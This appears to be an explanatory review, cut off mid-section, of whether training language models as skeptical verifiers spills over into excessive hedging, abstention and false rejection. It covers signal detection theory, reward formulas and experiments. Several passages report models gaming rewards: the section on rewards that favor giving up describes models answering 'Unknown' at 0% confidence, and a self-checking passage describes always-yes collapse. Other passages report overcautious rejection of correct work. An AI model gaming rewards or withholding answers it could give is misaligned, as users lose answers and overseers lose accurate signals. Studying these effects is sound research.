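# Does training language models to be skeptical verifiers make them hedge too much?

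## What spillover from verifier training would mean

Developers now train large language models to check work as well as produce it. A model that judges whether an answer, proof or claim is correct is called a *verifier*. *Spillover* is a change that training causes in a model's behavior outside the task it was trained on. For example, a model rewarded for finding fault might start to dispute a user's correct arithmetic or answer an easy history question with "possibly". Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would train a model purely as a skeptical verifier and then measure how much it hedges in ordinary conversation. The existing evidence comes from experiments that resemble this test to varying degrees.

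### How and why developers train verifiers

Three training methods are the most common. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule assigns each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In preference training, a person or another model picks one response from each pair, and the model learns to favor the picked response.

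Any of these can produce a verifier. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares reinforcement learning for verification with ordinary reinforcement learning for problem solving. A model learning to solve problems earns reward if its answer matches the reference solution. A model learning to verify gets a problem and a candidate solution, and earns reward if its verdict matches a label of correct or incorrect. This design rewards accepting correct solutions as much as rejecting incorrect ones, so it doesn't specifically encourage suspicion. In *one-sided training*, by contrast, doubt or rejection is always or nearly always the response that earns the reward.

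The clearest reason to train verifiers comes from mathematics. Rewarding correct final answers took models to the top of several competitions, but faulty reasoning can produce a right answer, and a proof often has no final number to check against an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a report on a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, add that models trained on final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. They therefore trained a verifier on proofs that human experts had scored, and used its scores as the reward for a model that writes proofs. In each round, the proof writer started from the verifier's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so it began with any habits of judgment the verifier had learned, though later training may have removed them.

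AI systems write more code than people can inspect, so OpenAI trained a code reviewer, which by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposite settings for such a tool. Checks that score a code-writing model during its training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they are over-sensitive. The reviewer that programmers see should raise few false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a code writer trained too hard against the over-sensitive checks may learn "overly cautious or stylised outputs that frustrate users". This is a warning rather than a measured result, but they build these systems, and their code writer and reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks.

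If the same model both grades output and talks to users, skepticism learned in verifier training could directly affect its conversations. A verifier that only grades other models' output can affect conversations only indirectly, through the models it grades.

### Hedging, abstention, false rejection and calibration

Suppose someone asks a model when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War. "Probably 1648" is a *hedge*, because it gives an answer but weakens the model's commitment to it. "I don't know" is *abstention*, because it gives no answer. If the user instead proposes 1648 and asks the model to check it, a reply that the date is wrong is a *false rejection*. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, uses "abstention" more broadly and counts expressions of uncertainty as a partial form of it. The narrower usage is better for tracing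 side effects, because a hedged answer still gives the user the date, unlike an abstention.

*Calibration* is the agreement, across many answers, between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard example of a perfectly calibrated model, one that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time.

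A calibrated model can therefore hedge often without hedging too much. If a model answers 100 questions about obscure medieval charters, says "I'm about 60% sure" each time, and gets 60 right, its accuracy warrants every hedge. If it says the same thing on 100 questions about capital cities and gets 99 right, that is *excessive hedging*, which means hedging or abstaining where the model's own accuracy does not warrant it. The number of hedges is the same in both cases, so identifying excessive hedging also requires measuring the model's accuracy on the same questions.

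Good overall calibration doesn't rule out excessive hedging either. Across the two sets of questions combined, the model is right on 159 of 200, so it could say "80% sure" every time and look calibrated, even though its stated confidence would be too low for the capitals and too high for the charters. Any average over a broad set of questions could hide such errors. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that hedges on every response gives its users no useful signal.

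### Four distances

Spillover could show up close to the trained task or a long way from it. Four distances cover the range:

1. **Within the checking task itself.** A model that trained on competition proofs rejects correct proofs, perhaps from a neighboring branch of mathematics.
2. **In how the model treats users' claims.** A user mentions a true fact on the way to a question, and the model disputes it although nobody asked for a check.
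3. **In how the model words or withholds its own answers.** The model knows the capital of Australia and writes that it "may be" Canberra, or declines to answer.
4. **In unrelated tasks.** The model grows hesitant about planning a trip or using a tool, where there is no claim to judge.

Strictly speaking, spillover begins once the material differs from the training proofs, since a change on proofs just like them is only the training taking effect. But most measurements use such proofs, so a scale of distance from the training task has to include the checking task itself. Results at one distance do not show what happens at the others. For example, a verifier could reject far too many correct proofs and still tell a user without hedging that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

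### Sensitivity and criterion

"More skeptical" can mean better at telling false claims from correct ones, or readier to reject claims in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study decisions under uncertainty, measures the two separately. In this theory, each claim presents the verifier with some amount of apparent evidence of error, and the verifier rejects the claim when that amount passes a threshold. False claims present more of this evidence on average, but the amounts for false and correct claims form overlapping bell curves. *Sensitivity*, written d', is the distance between the curves' centers in units of their spread. It measures how well the verifier tells false claims from correct ones, regardless of how readily it rejects. The *criterion*, written c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centers. A lower c means the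 verifier needs less apparent evidence of error to reject a claim.

Both come from two observable rates. Let H be the share of errors that the verifier flags (its *error detection rate*) and F the share of correct items that it flags. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

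Suppose a verifier with sensitivity d' = 2 checks 1,000 claims, 200 of them false. With its criterion c at 0, it flags 0.84 of the false claims (H) and 0.16 of the true ones (F). If training lowers c to −0.5 without changing d', H rises to 0.93 and F to 0.31. The last row of the table shows a verifier whose sensitivity has improved.

| Verifier | Errors caught, of 200 | Correct claims rejected, of 800 | Verdicts that are right |
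|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 2, c = 0 | 168 | 127 | 84% |
| d' = 2, c = −0.5 | 187 | 247 | 74% |
| d' = 2.5, c = −0.25 | 187 | 127 | 86% |

Lowering the criterion catches about 18 more errors but wrongly rejects about 120 more correct claims. The models in the lower two rows would score the same on a test made up only of false claims. The model in the middle row looks more careful than before but is no better at telling true claims from false ones.

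That trade produces about six and a half false rejections per extra error caught, which could be worthwhile if the errors are security holes but not if they are typos. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) give the general rule, in the context of people checking AI output, that the best threshold depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. By their formula, the best criterion for these 1,000 claims is about +0.7 if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. That is more lenient than either setting in the example because four claims in five are true. They also point out that a test that scores only caught errors rewards suspicion.

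Developers sometimes make rejection easier on purpose. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a suite of tests for writing and checking advanced proofs, uses "pessimistic verification", which accepts a proof only if all eight passes of the verifier accept it. If each pass wrongly rejected 5% of correct proofs, and the passes erred independently, the rule would reject 34% of them. Passes by one model tend to share mistakes, so the real figure should be lower. Eight passes also gather more evidence than one, so the rule may well improve sensitivity.

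Real models differ in the way the example describes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two small models had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but opposite faults on a benchmark about when to call a software tool. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time.

The formulas have two limitations. First, they assume that both bell curves are equally wide, but Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal widths in all three of the small models he tested on factual questions. When the widths differ, moving the threshold alone can change the measured d', so a study that measures a verifier at several thresholds is more trustworthy than one that reports a single pair of rates. Second, c can fall even when the threshold hasn't moved. If training made every claim look slightly more suspect,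 including true ones, it would produce the same numbers as a threshold shift.

### Three rival hypotheses

Verifier training might improve sensitivity, so that the model catches more errors without rejecting more correct work. It might only shift the criterion, so that the model rejects more of both. Or it might make the model more doubtful in general, even when it has no work to check. A mixture of these effects is likely.

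Psychologists have disagreed about whether teaching people to spot misinformation also makes them doubt true news. Browser games such as *Bad News* aim to teach this skill. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed five studies of two such games and found that players called more news false, including true stories, but got no better at telling the two apart. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants, and found better discrimination and no general rise in skepticism. The larger analysis should count for more, so teaching people to look for falsehood need not make them cynical, although this is weak evidence about how training affects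 a language model.

For language models, the closest evidence on the first two hypotheses comes from Dong and colleagues, who asked models whether a tool suited a situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that pushed it toward "Yes", then trained four models to imitate copies of themselves pushed in that direction. The criterion moved in all four, with no significant change in sensitivity, and it moved the same way on six outside benchmarks. Training on the correct answers instead raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, improved sensitivity and also moved the criterion, but the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the outside benchmarks.

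If verifiers behave like that, training would make them readier to reject on other tasks without giving them the skill that justifies rejecting. There are reasons to be cautious about this inference, though. The task was deciding when to act, and the researchers deliberately pushed the models toward acting rather than finding the shift as a by-product. On yes-or-no questions, much of the shift was a bias toward the word "Yes". On the two benchmarks without that format, some of the shift still carried over in both models tested, so that bias doesn't explain all of it.

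The character hypothesis comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its initial training text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, prolonged reward for finding faults could turn the Assistant into a fault-finding character. Developers already shape models' character deliberately, but *Lecture 13* of the RLHF Book's course on post-training calls the practice largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

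Most of the evidence here concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect, in one model, to a small set of internal directions that existed before the harmful training. Blocking those directions during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment. An earlier control experiment may be more relevant to verifiers. When researchers presented the insecure code that had caused broad misalignment as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. A model that treats fault-finding as a reviewer's job might likewise do it only when reviewing.

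Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the effect was weaker on prompts whose internal representations were further from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Reformatting the training data without changing its content cut the effect by about half. When a model was instead instructed to play an evil character, the effect did not weaken with distance, which is their main reason for thinking that the training effect differs from role-play. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that the strength of a trait in the subject area a model was trained on predicts its strength in another area. For any given pair of areas, this relationship follows nearly the same line across model families and sizes. That finding is compatible with either explanation.

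None of these experiments trained a model to doubt, but they suggest a way to test the dispute. If Li and colleagues are right, and if doubt spreads as harmfulness does, the effect of verifier training should be strongest on material that resembles the checking task and fade as tasks resemble it less. If the training instead changes the model's character, the effect should still be visible in unrelated tasks, such as planning a trip.

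## What the training rewards predict

A reward rule determines which behavior scores highest, so we can work out before any experiment in which situations, if any, a model that learned its task perfectly would doubt too much. Actual training only approximates perfect learning.

### The abstention threshold

A common rule for teaching abstention gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

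p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

This is above zero only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 50% when λ = 1 and 90% when λ = 9. Most benchmarks use λ = 0, so a guess never scores worse than abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

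The right λ depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't give numbers. Every λ above zero satisfies that ranking, so the ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 100%.

Suppose a developer trains a model with λ = 9 for medical questions, and the model applies the same 90% threshold to pub-quiz questions, where a wrong answer loses only as many points as a right one gains (λ = 1). If the model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 quiz questions right, it abstains on all of them and scores 0. Answering them all would have produced about 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, for a score of about +60. The model could still report its 80% confidence accurately if asked, so a calibration test would not detect the problem.

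A confidence threshold can also describe models that are not known to have been trained with this exact reward. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. By the formula, this threshold suits tasks in which the penalty for a wrong answer is about 3.3 times the reward for a right one, so it would be too cautious for a pub quiz and too bold for choosing a drug dose.

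One remedy is to state the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust its threshold, as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow such instructions. But people chatting with an assistant rarely state a penalty, and the formula doesn't determine which threshold the model will use when they don't.

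The training algorithm can also move the threshold. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight responses abstain and four are wrong, the rewards are 0 and −1 with λ = 1, and 0 and −9 with λ = 9, but after the division both cases give +1 for abstaining and −1 for being wrong. He and colleagues point out that the size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct, wrong and abstaining responses, which were rare in their training runs. With groups of two, training pushes equally toward answering and abstaining at p = 50%, whatever λ is. A harsh penalty may therefore teach less caution than the formula predicts, unless the developer removes the division, as He and colleagues did.

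Harsh penalties can also produce more caution than the formula predicts. At λ = 20, a model should still answer whenever it is more than about 95% sure, but *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that a small model trained on logic puzzles at this setting came to abstain on every puzzle. A plausible reason is that early in training, when the model makes many mistakes, abstaining on every puzzle earns more reward than answering every puzzle. Once the model stops answering, it has no rewarded answers to learn from.

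### A reward for accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can give an answer along with a number for its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models with the reward

z − (q − z)²

where q is the stated confidence and z is now simply 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure long used to grade weather forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

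p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows that the best report for any given answer is q = p, which earns p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The reward therefore encourages both calibration and accuracy, with no tradeoff between them.

This reward gives a model no incentive to understate its confidence. A model with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average if it reports 80%, and 0.60 if it reports either 60% or 100%. Understating confidence lowers the average reward exactly as much as overstating it by the same amount. But an error of ten percentage points lowers it by only 0.01, so training may leave errors of that size in place.

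Any errors that remain are more likely to be overconfident, because models rarely state low confidence before training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three models before this kind of training and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model tries. They prove that its push toward or away from any confidence value shrinks in proportion to how rarely the model states that value, so a model that almost never says "30%" will be slow to learn when 30% is right.

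### Rewards that favor giving up

Small changes to the calibration reward can make deliberate failure score higher than an honest attempt. If a developer drops the first z and rewards only −(q − z)², a model that tries its best and reports its confidence honestly averages −p(1 − p), which is below zero unless it is certain. A model that writes nonsense and reports 0% confidence scores 0, the highest possible score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this *confidence reward hacking*, and the models they trained on this reward ended with almost no correct answers.

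Restoring the reward for correctness helps only if it is large enough relative to the confidence term. If the squared term has weight k, an honest attempt earns on average

p − kp(1 − p)

With k = 2 this equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model with a 40% chance of solving a problem averages a reward of −0.08 by trying and 0 by giving up. It should therefore answer the easier questions normally and give up on the harder ones, and Tan and colleagues saw accuracy fall most on the hardest questions in one of their datasets. Some responses under rewards of this type were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A model that responds this way is withholding answers it had a fair chance of getting right, though to a user it would look modest.

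Damani and colleagues derived a condition that rules this out. If honest confidence already earns the most for any given answer, the condition amounts to requiring that a right answer never earn less than a wrong answer stated with the same confidence q. When the squared term has weight k = 1, the right answer earns 2q more than the wrong one, which is never negative. When k = 2, the difference is 4q − 1, so the condition fails for confidence below 25%. It holds at every confidence level only if k is 1 or less.

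Replacing the squared term with a logarithmic one, another standard way to score forecasts, breaks the condition more severely. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the confidence assigned to a right answer approaches 0, so no fixed bonus for correctness can always outweigh it. Developers can fix this by giving the logarithm a small weight and barring confidence values very close to 0 or 1.

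Tan and colleagues extend the condition to rewards in which the bonus for correctness varies with confidence, and show that the calibration reward and the abstention reward belong to the same family. In a quiz with a random threshold t, suppose the model answers only if its stated confidence exceeds t, and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the thresholds have density 2(1 − t), so that low ones are more likely than high ones, the average score is exactly z − (q − z)². Stating 70% therefore amounts to answering whenever the threshold is below 70% and abstaining otherwise. A model trained this way has to learn its chance of being right across the whole range of penalties, whereas training with a single λ only requires it to learn whether that chance is above or below one threshold.

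A reward can meet all these conditions and still favor underconfidence over overconfidence. One reward that Tan and colleagues study gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. Honest reporting still maximizes the expected reward, but overstating confidence lowers it more than understating confidence by the same amount. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, overstating by 15 points lowers the expected reward by 0.127, and understating by 15 points lowers it by 0.038. Under the calibration reward, either error lowers it by 0.0225. If training stops short of the optimum, the first reward should therefore leave more underconfidence than the calibration reward does. The models that Tan and colleagues trained mostly differed in this direction.

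### When errors are rarer in use than in training

A verifier can also over-reject because the world it works in contains fewer errors than its training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is wrong are the odds before looking at it, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the claim itself:

odds of error = (share wrong ÷ share right) × strength of evidence

If half the training claims are wrong, the first factor is 1. If 20% of claims are wrong where the verifier is used, the factor should be 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one quarter. A verifier that keeps its training odds therefore overstates the odds of error fourfold. For a claim with a true 20% chance of being wrong, it raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 1, and so gives a 50% chance. If three quarters of the training claims were wrong, it would overstate the odds twelvefold.

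| True chance that the claim is wrong | Apparent chance after training on half-wrong data | Apparent chance after training on data 75% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 39% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 80% | 92% |

The verifier's sensitivity is unchanged because the evidence in each claim is the same. Only its criterion is wrong for the setting. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, training on balanced data, where half the claims are false, would leave a verifier with d' = 2 at c = 0, while the best criterion is about +0.7. The verifier would catch 168 errors, compared with 124 at the best criterion, but it would wrongly reject 127 correct claims, compared with 36.

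*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) corrects for a change in class shares by multiplying each predicted probability by the ratio of the class's new share to its old one, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. It also shows how to estimate the new shares from unlabeled data. In a test on artificial data, a small neural network was trained on equal numbers of two classes and applied where one class made up 10% of cases. Adjusting to the estimated shares raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% without retraining.

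The derivation assumes that right and wrong claims each look the same in the two settings and that only their proportions differ. That is reasonable if a proof verifier moves from one batch of competition proofs to another, but much less safe if it moves to remarks in conversation, where mistakes take different forms. The fourfold figure therefore applies best within the checking task itself. A language model might also judge from context how common errors are, and be less suspicious where they are rarer.

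Even a verifier with a suitable criterion will raise many false alarms where errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for invented citations in papers, assuming that about 2% of citations are invented. The best tools found one invented citation for every 6 to 10 flags, and the most aggressive found fewer than one for every 35. A high share of false alarms among a verifier's flags is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that training made it too suspicious. The share of correct items it rejects is better evidence.

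### Why one-sided training cannot teach discrimination

Let s be the share of training items that are wrong. A verifier that earns 1 for each right verdict and 0 otherwise averages

sH + (1 − s)(1 − F)

where H is its error detection rate and F its rate of false rejection, as before. If every training item is wrong, s = 1 and the formula reduces to H. The false rejection rate has disappeared. A verifier that rejects exactly what is false and one that rejects everything give identical verdicts on every training item, so they earn identical rewards. No amount of such data can favor the first over the second.

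Adding a few correct items to the training data helps only a little. If 95% of the items are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything earns an average reward of 0.95. A verifier with d' = 2 and the best possible criterion earns 0.96, and it still rejects 68% of the correct items. Telling right from wrong therefore adds only about 0.01 to the reward, so training does little to develop that skill when the verifier can reject everything from the start.

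The same reasoning applies to other training that teaches models to doubt. If every user who objects during training is mistaken, a model that always holds firm earns the same reward as one that holds firm only against mistaken objections. Likewise, if every question in an abstention dataset is unanswerable, a model that always declines does as well as one that declines only what it cannot answer.

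This argument shows that the reward permits blanket rejection, but not that it causes it. A model that could already tell good proofs from bad ones might keep doing so, since nothing in the data penalizes accepting correct proofs. But each rewarded rejection may make rejection more likely in general, and the data has no correct proofs whose acceptance would be rewarded to offset this. How the model treats correct proofs therefore depends on its earlier training and on how it generalizes from the new training.

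A verifier's training data can be mostly errors without anyone intending it, because a model learning hard mathematics gets most problems wrong. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that its verifier exploited the reward when about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, and that using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies. The first keeps one correct and one incorrect response per question. The second divides the reward for a right verdict on a correct or incorrect response by how common that kind of response is, so always answering "wrong" earns the same average reward as always answering "correct".

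Balancing does not remove the base-rate effect. A verifier trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, or with rewards adjusted to mimic that balance, will still reject too many solutions where only 20% are wrong, unless someone adjusts its threshold for rejection after training. Balancing is still useful because it rewards the verifier for telling right solutions from wrong ones.

Self-checking can push a model to be less skeptical. If the model's own verdicts serve as the reward for its answers, it can raise its score by approving more of them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls the result "always-yes collapse". Whether we should expect verifier training to produce doubt therefore depends on what the training rewards.

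### Verdicts, numbers and wording

All these predictions concern things that the reward scores: a verdict, a choice to answer or abstain, or a stated number. The reward doesn't score ordinary hedging. If an automatic grader looks only for the right city, "Canberra" and "it may possibly be Canberra" earn the same reward. A model could report 95% confidence in the field reserved for it and surround the answer with caveats without losing any reward. The reward therefore doesn't constrain how hedged the wording becomes, just as one-sided data doesn't constrain how the model treats correct work.

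A model's stated confidence also doesn't have to determine what it does. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer and gradually raised it. Their stated confidence stayed almost constant, as it should, since a harsher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. It also remained just as useful for ranking answers. But the models failed to abstain even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice. Training that makes stated confidence more accurate might therefore leave the decision to answer unchanged, and the mathematics of the reward can't show whether a change in either would affect how the model phrases an answer in conversation.

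## Experiments that train models to find errors

No published study appears to train a verifier and then measure how much it hedges in ordinary conversation. The closest experiments train models to judge or criticize answers, mostly in mathematics, and then measure related behavior, such as how long the model reasons before settling on an answer or how often it rejects a correct claim.

### Solving problems after learning only to judge

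*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* has the fullest comparison. The researchers trained one copy of a model only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. They did this with three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. At each step, the judging copy attempted 128 problems eight times each but received no reward for solving them. A program checked the answers. The researchers discarded garbled attempts and problems that the model never got right, then chose 128 attempts for it to judge, half right and half wrong.

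After 1,000 steps, both copies were tested on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy and average response length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
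| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

At the largest size, the copy trained to judge was about as accurate as the copy trained to solve, and it wrote roughly a quarter as much text. If learning to judge had made the model indecisive, we would expect it to recheck its work at length or fail to settle on an answer. This evidence concerns the model's own answers, the third of the four distances, but only in mathematics.

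The shorter responses do not seem to come from careless work. When the researchers gave the 7B (7-billion-parameter) models partial solutions containing planted mistakes, the copy trained to judge recovered more often than both the copy trained to solve and the original model. Learning to judge first also did not do much harm to later training, as a 7B model that spent 400 steps judging and then 600 solving reached 38.7%. This matters for systems like DeepSeek's, where the proof writer starts from the verifier's weights.

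However, the comparison omits the untrained model's accuracy and response length, so the difference in length may have arisen because training to solve lengthened responses, not because training to judge shortened them. Which copy was more accurate also depended on the benchmark. The 7B judging copy scored 11.7% on one competition, compared with 18.1% for the solving copy, but 74.7% compared with 70.9% on an easier set. Length is also an imperfect measure of hedging, since a short response such as "Probably 12" can still hedge.

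### Doubt during reasoning

In *VeriThinker*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their untrained versions. They took models that already reason at length, showed them worked solutions, and taught them to give one of two fixed replies: "Yes, I'm sure that every step is absolutely correct" for a correct solution, or "No, I think there might be some mistakes in the proposed solution" for an incorrect one. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the average response of a 7B model fell from 3,790 tokens to 2,125 after training, while accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.8%.

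Chen and colleagues also measured something close to self-doubt, the tendency of reasoning models to write "Wait" before they recheck a step. They took correct solutions to 50 problems, cut each one just before the original model's first "Wait", and computed how likely each model was to write that word next. Verifier training made it much less likely. When they planted an error, such as changing 3 × 7 = 21 to 3 × 7 = 27, the trained model was about one percentage point more likely than the original to write "Wait". A comparison model with ordinary fine-tuning was less likely to write it in both cases.

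In signal detection terms, the verifier-trained model's sensitivity improved, while the comparison model mainly shifted its criterion toward accepting. The drop in doubt on correct steps may be exaggerated, because the researchers cut the solutions exactly where the original model had expressed doubt, and almost any change to the model would make doubt less likely at those points. But that selection doesn't explain why the drop disappeared when the steps contained errors.

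Chen and colleagues then varied the replies used in training. The model's reasoning still became shorter without losing accuracy when they swapped the replies, so that it approved wrong solutions and rejected right ones, and when they replaced the replies with "North" and "South". Assigning replies at random did not have this effect. The benefit therefore came from learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the doubtful or confident tone of the replies made little difference to reasoning length. These tests don't show whether a phrase like "I think there might be" also turned up more often in the model's ordinary answers.

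Verification practice doesn't always reduce self-doubt, and its effect may depend on what else the model is learning. *Thinker* (2025) trained models to give a quick answer, check it, make a slower attempt and write a summary. The resulting model used fewer words such as "wait" and "however" in its reasoning. But when the researchers removed the summary step for a small model, those words became more frequent and response lengths fluctuated widely during training.

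### Correct answers changed to wrong ones

Checking improves accuracy only if the checker accepts most correct work. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves a version of this claim and finds the same pattern in very small models, where rechecking helps even with a weak verifier, as long as the model doesn't reject too many correct steps.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, counted how often a critic spoiled correct answers. They had a model critique its own solutions, kept the critiques that proved accurate, and trained the model on them. They then gave it another model's answers to 30 competition problems, seven of them right. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

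| Critic | Right answers made wrong, of 7 | Wrong answers made right, of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 1 |
| After critique training | 1 | 4 |
| After further reinforcement learning | 1 | 9 |

The critic clearly became better at repairing mistakes. The share of problems with spoiled answers fell from 6.7% to 3.3%, but that is a difference of one problem, so it is almost no evidence about false rejection. Both results are at the first distance, within the checking task itself.

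In the same experiments, one version of the model received something close to one-sided training, with 1,000 critiques of wrong answers and none that confirmed right ones. Its average accuracy at solving problems rose from 58.5% to 60.8%. Adding 500 confirming critiques raised it to 61.7%, and adding more brought no further gain. However, each critique also supplied the correct answer, so the model was learning mathematics as well as criticism. Solving accuracy also doesn't measure how often this version would reject a correct answer, which is where one-sided training should do the most harm. Wang, Song and colleagues warn that their method could make a model "overly cautious" and lead it to correct steps that are already valid.

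### Effects on general chat

The evidence closest to ordinary conversation is a set of chat scores in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained a 7B mathematics model on 50,000 critiques written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. About two thirds of the questions were mathematical, and the rest covered subjects such as physics, business and the humanities. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, so the training data included approval as well as criticism.

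They then tested the critique-trained model on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades replies to general questions out of ten. The critique-trained model scored 6.49, up from 4.79 before training. The best of three versions trained to imitate answers scored 5.41, and Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 5.49. The critique-trained model also followed instructions slightly better than the others.

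If critique training had made the model evasive or quarrelsome in general, its chat score would probably have fallen. But the starting model had little training in conversation, so practice at writing explanations of any kind might have raised the score. An overall grade could also hide a moderate increase in hedging, or rise because of it if the grader liked cautious prose. The gain also depends on the starting model. Wang, Song and colleagues used the same kind of critiques to train a model that already reasoned at length, and its accuracy on competition problems fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. They attribute the fall to the critiques being short.

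One experiment counted hedges before and after training, but it trained the model on a judge's ratings rather than training it to judge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes preference training for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on response pairs rated by a language model. Across three tests for invented details, the trained model used "appears to be" and its variants about twice as often as before, "seems to be" about four times as often, and "possibly" roughly a fifth more often.

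This suggests that a grader's preferences about wording could indirectly reach another model. It doesn't show that the model hedges too much, since a model that often misreads images has good reason to write "appears to be". The grader also had no special training in skepticism, and the researchers counted hedges on image tasks, not in general conversation.

### Refusing sound claims

The most extreme case of false rejection comes from *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, October 2026), a preprint about judging whether evidence supports a causal claim. Yin gave models an analysis and told them to act on it, but didn't ask them whether it was sound. Some analyses had a statistical flaw. For example, one might conclude that a course raises salaries because the graduates who answered a survey earn more, although most graduates never answered. A good model should object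 to the flawed analyses and act on the sound ones.

The experiment had four arms:

- **Baseline.** Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with no further training.
- **General reasoning.** A 14B model trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, with no special training in judging evidence.
- **Matched training.** The baseline model, fine-tuned on 1,063 prompts with suitable responses. It then went through reinforcement learning that penalized refusing sound claims.
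- **Scrambled training.** The same procedure, except that fine-tuning paired prompts with responses written for other prompts.

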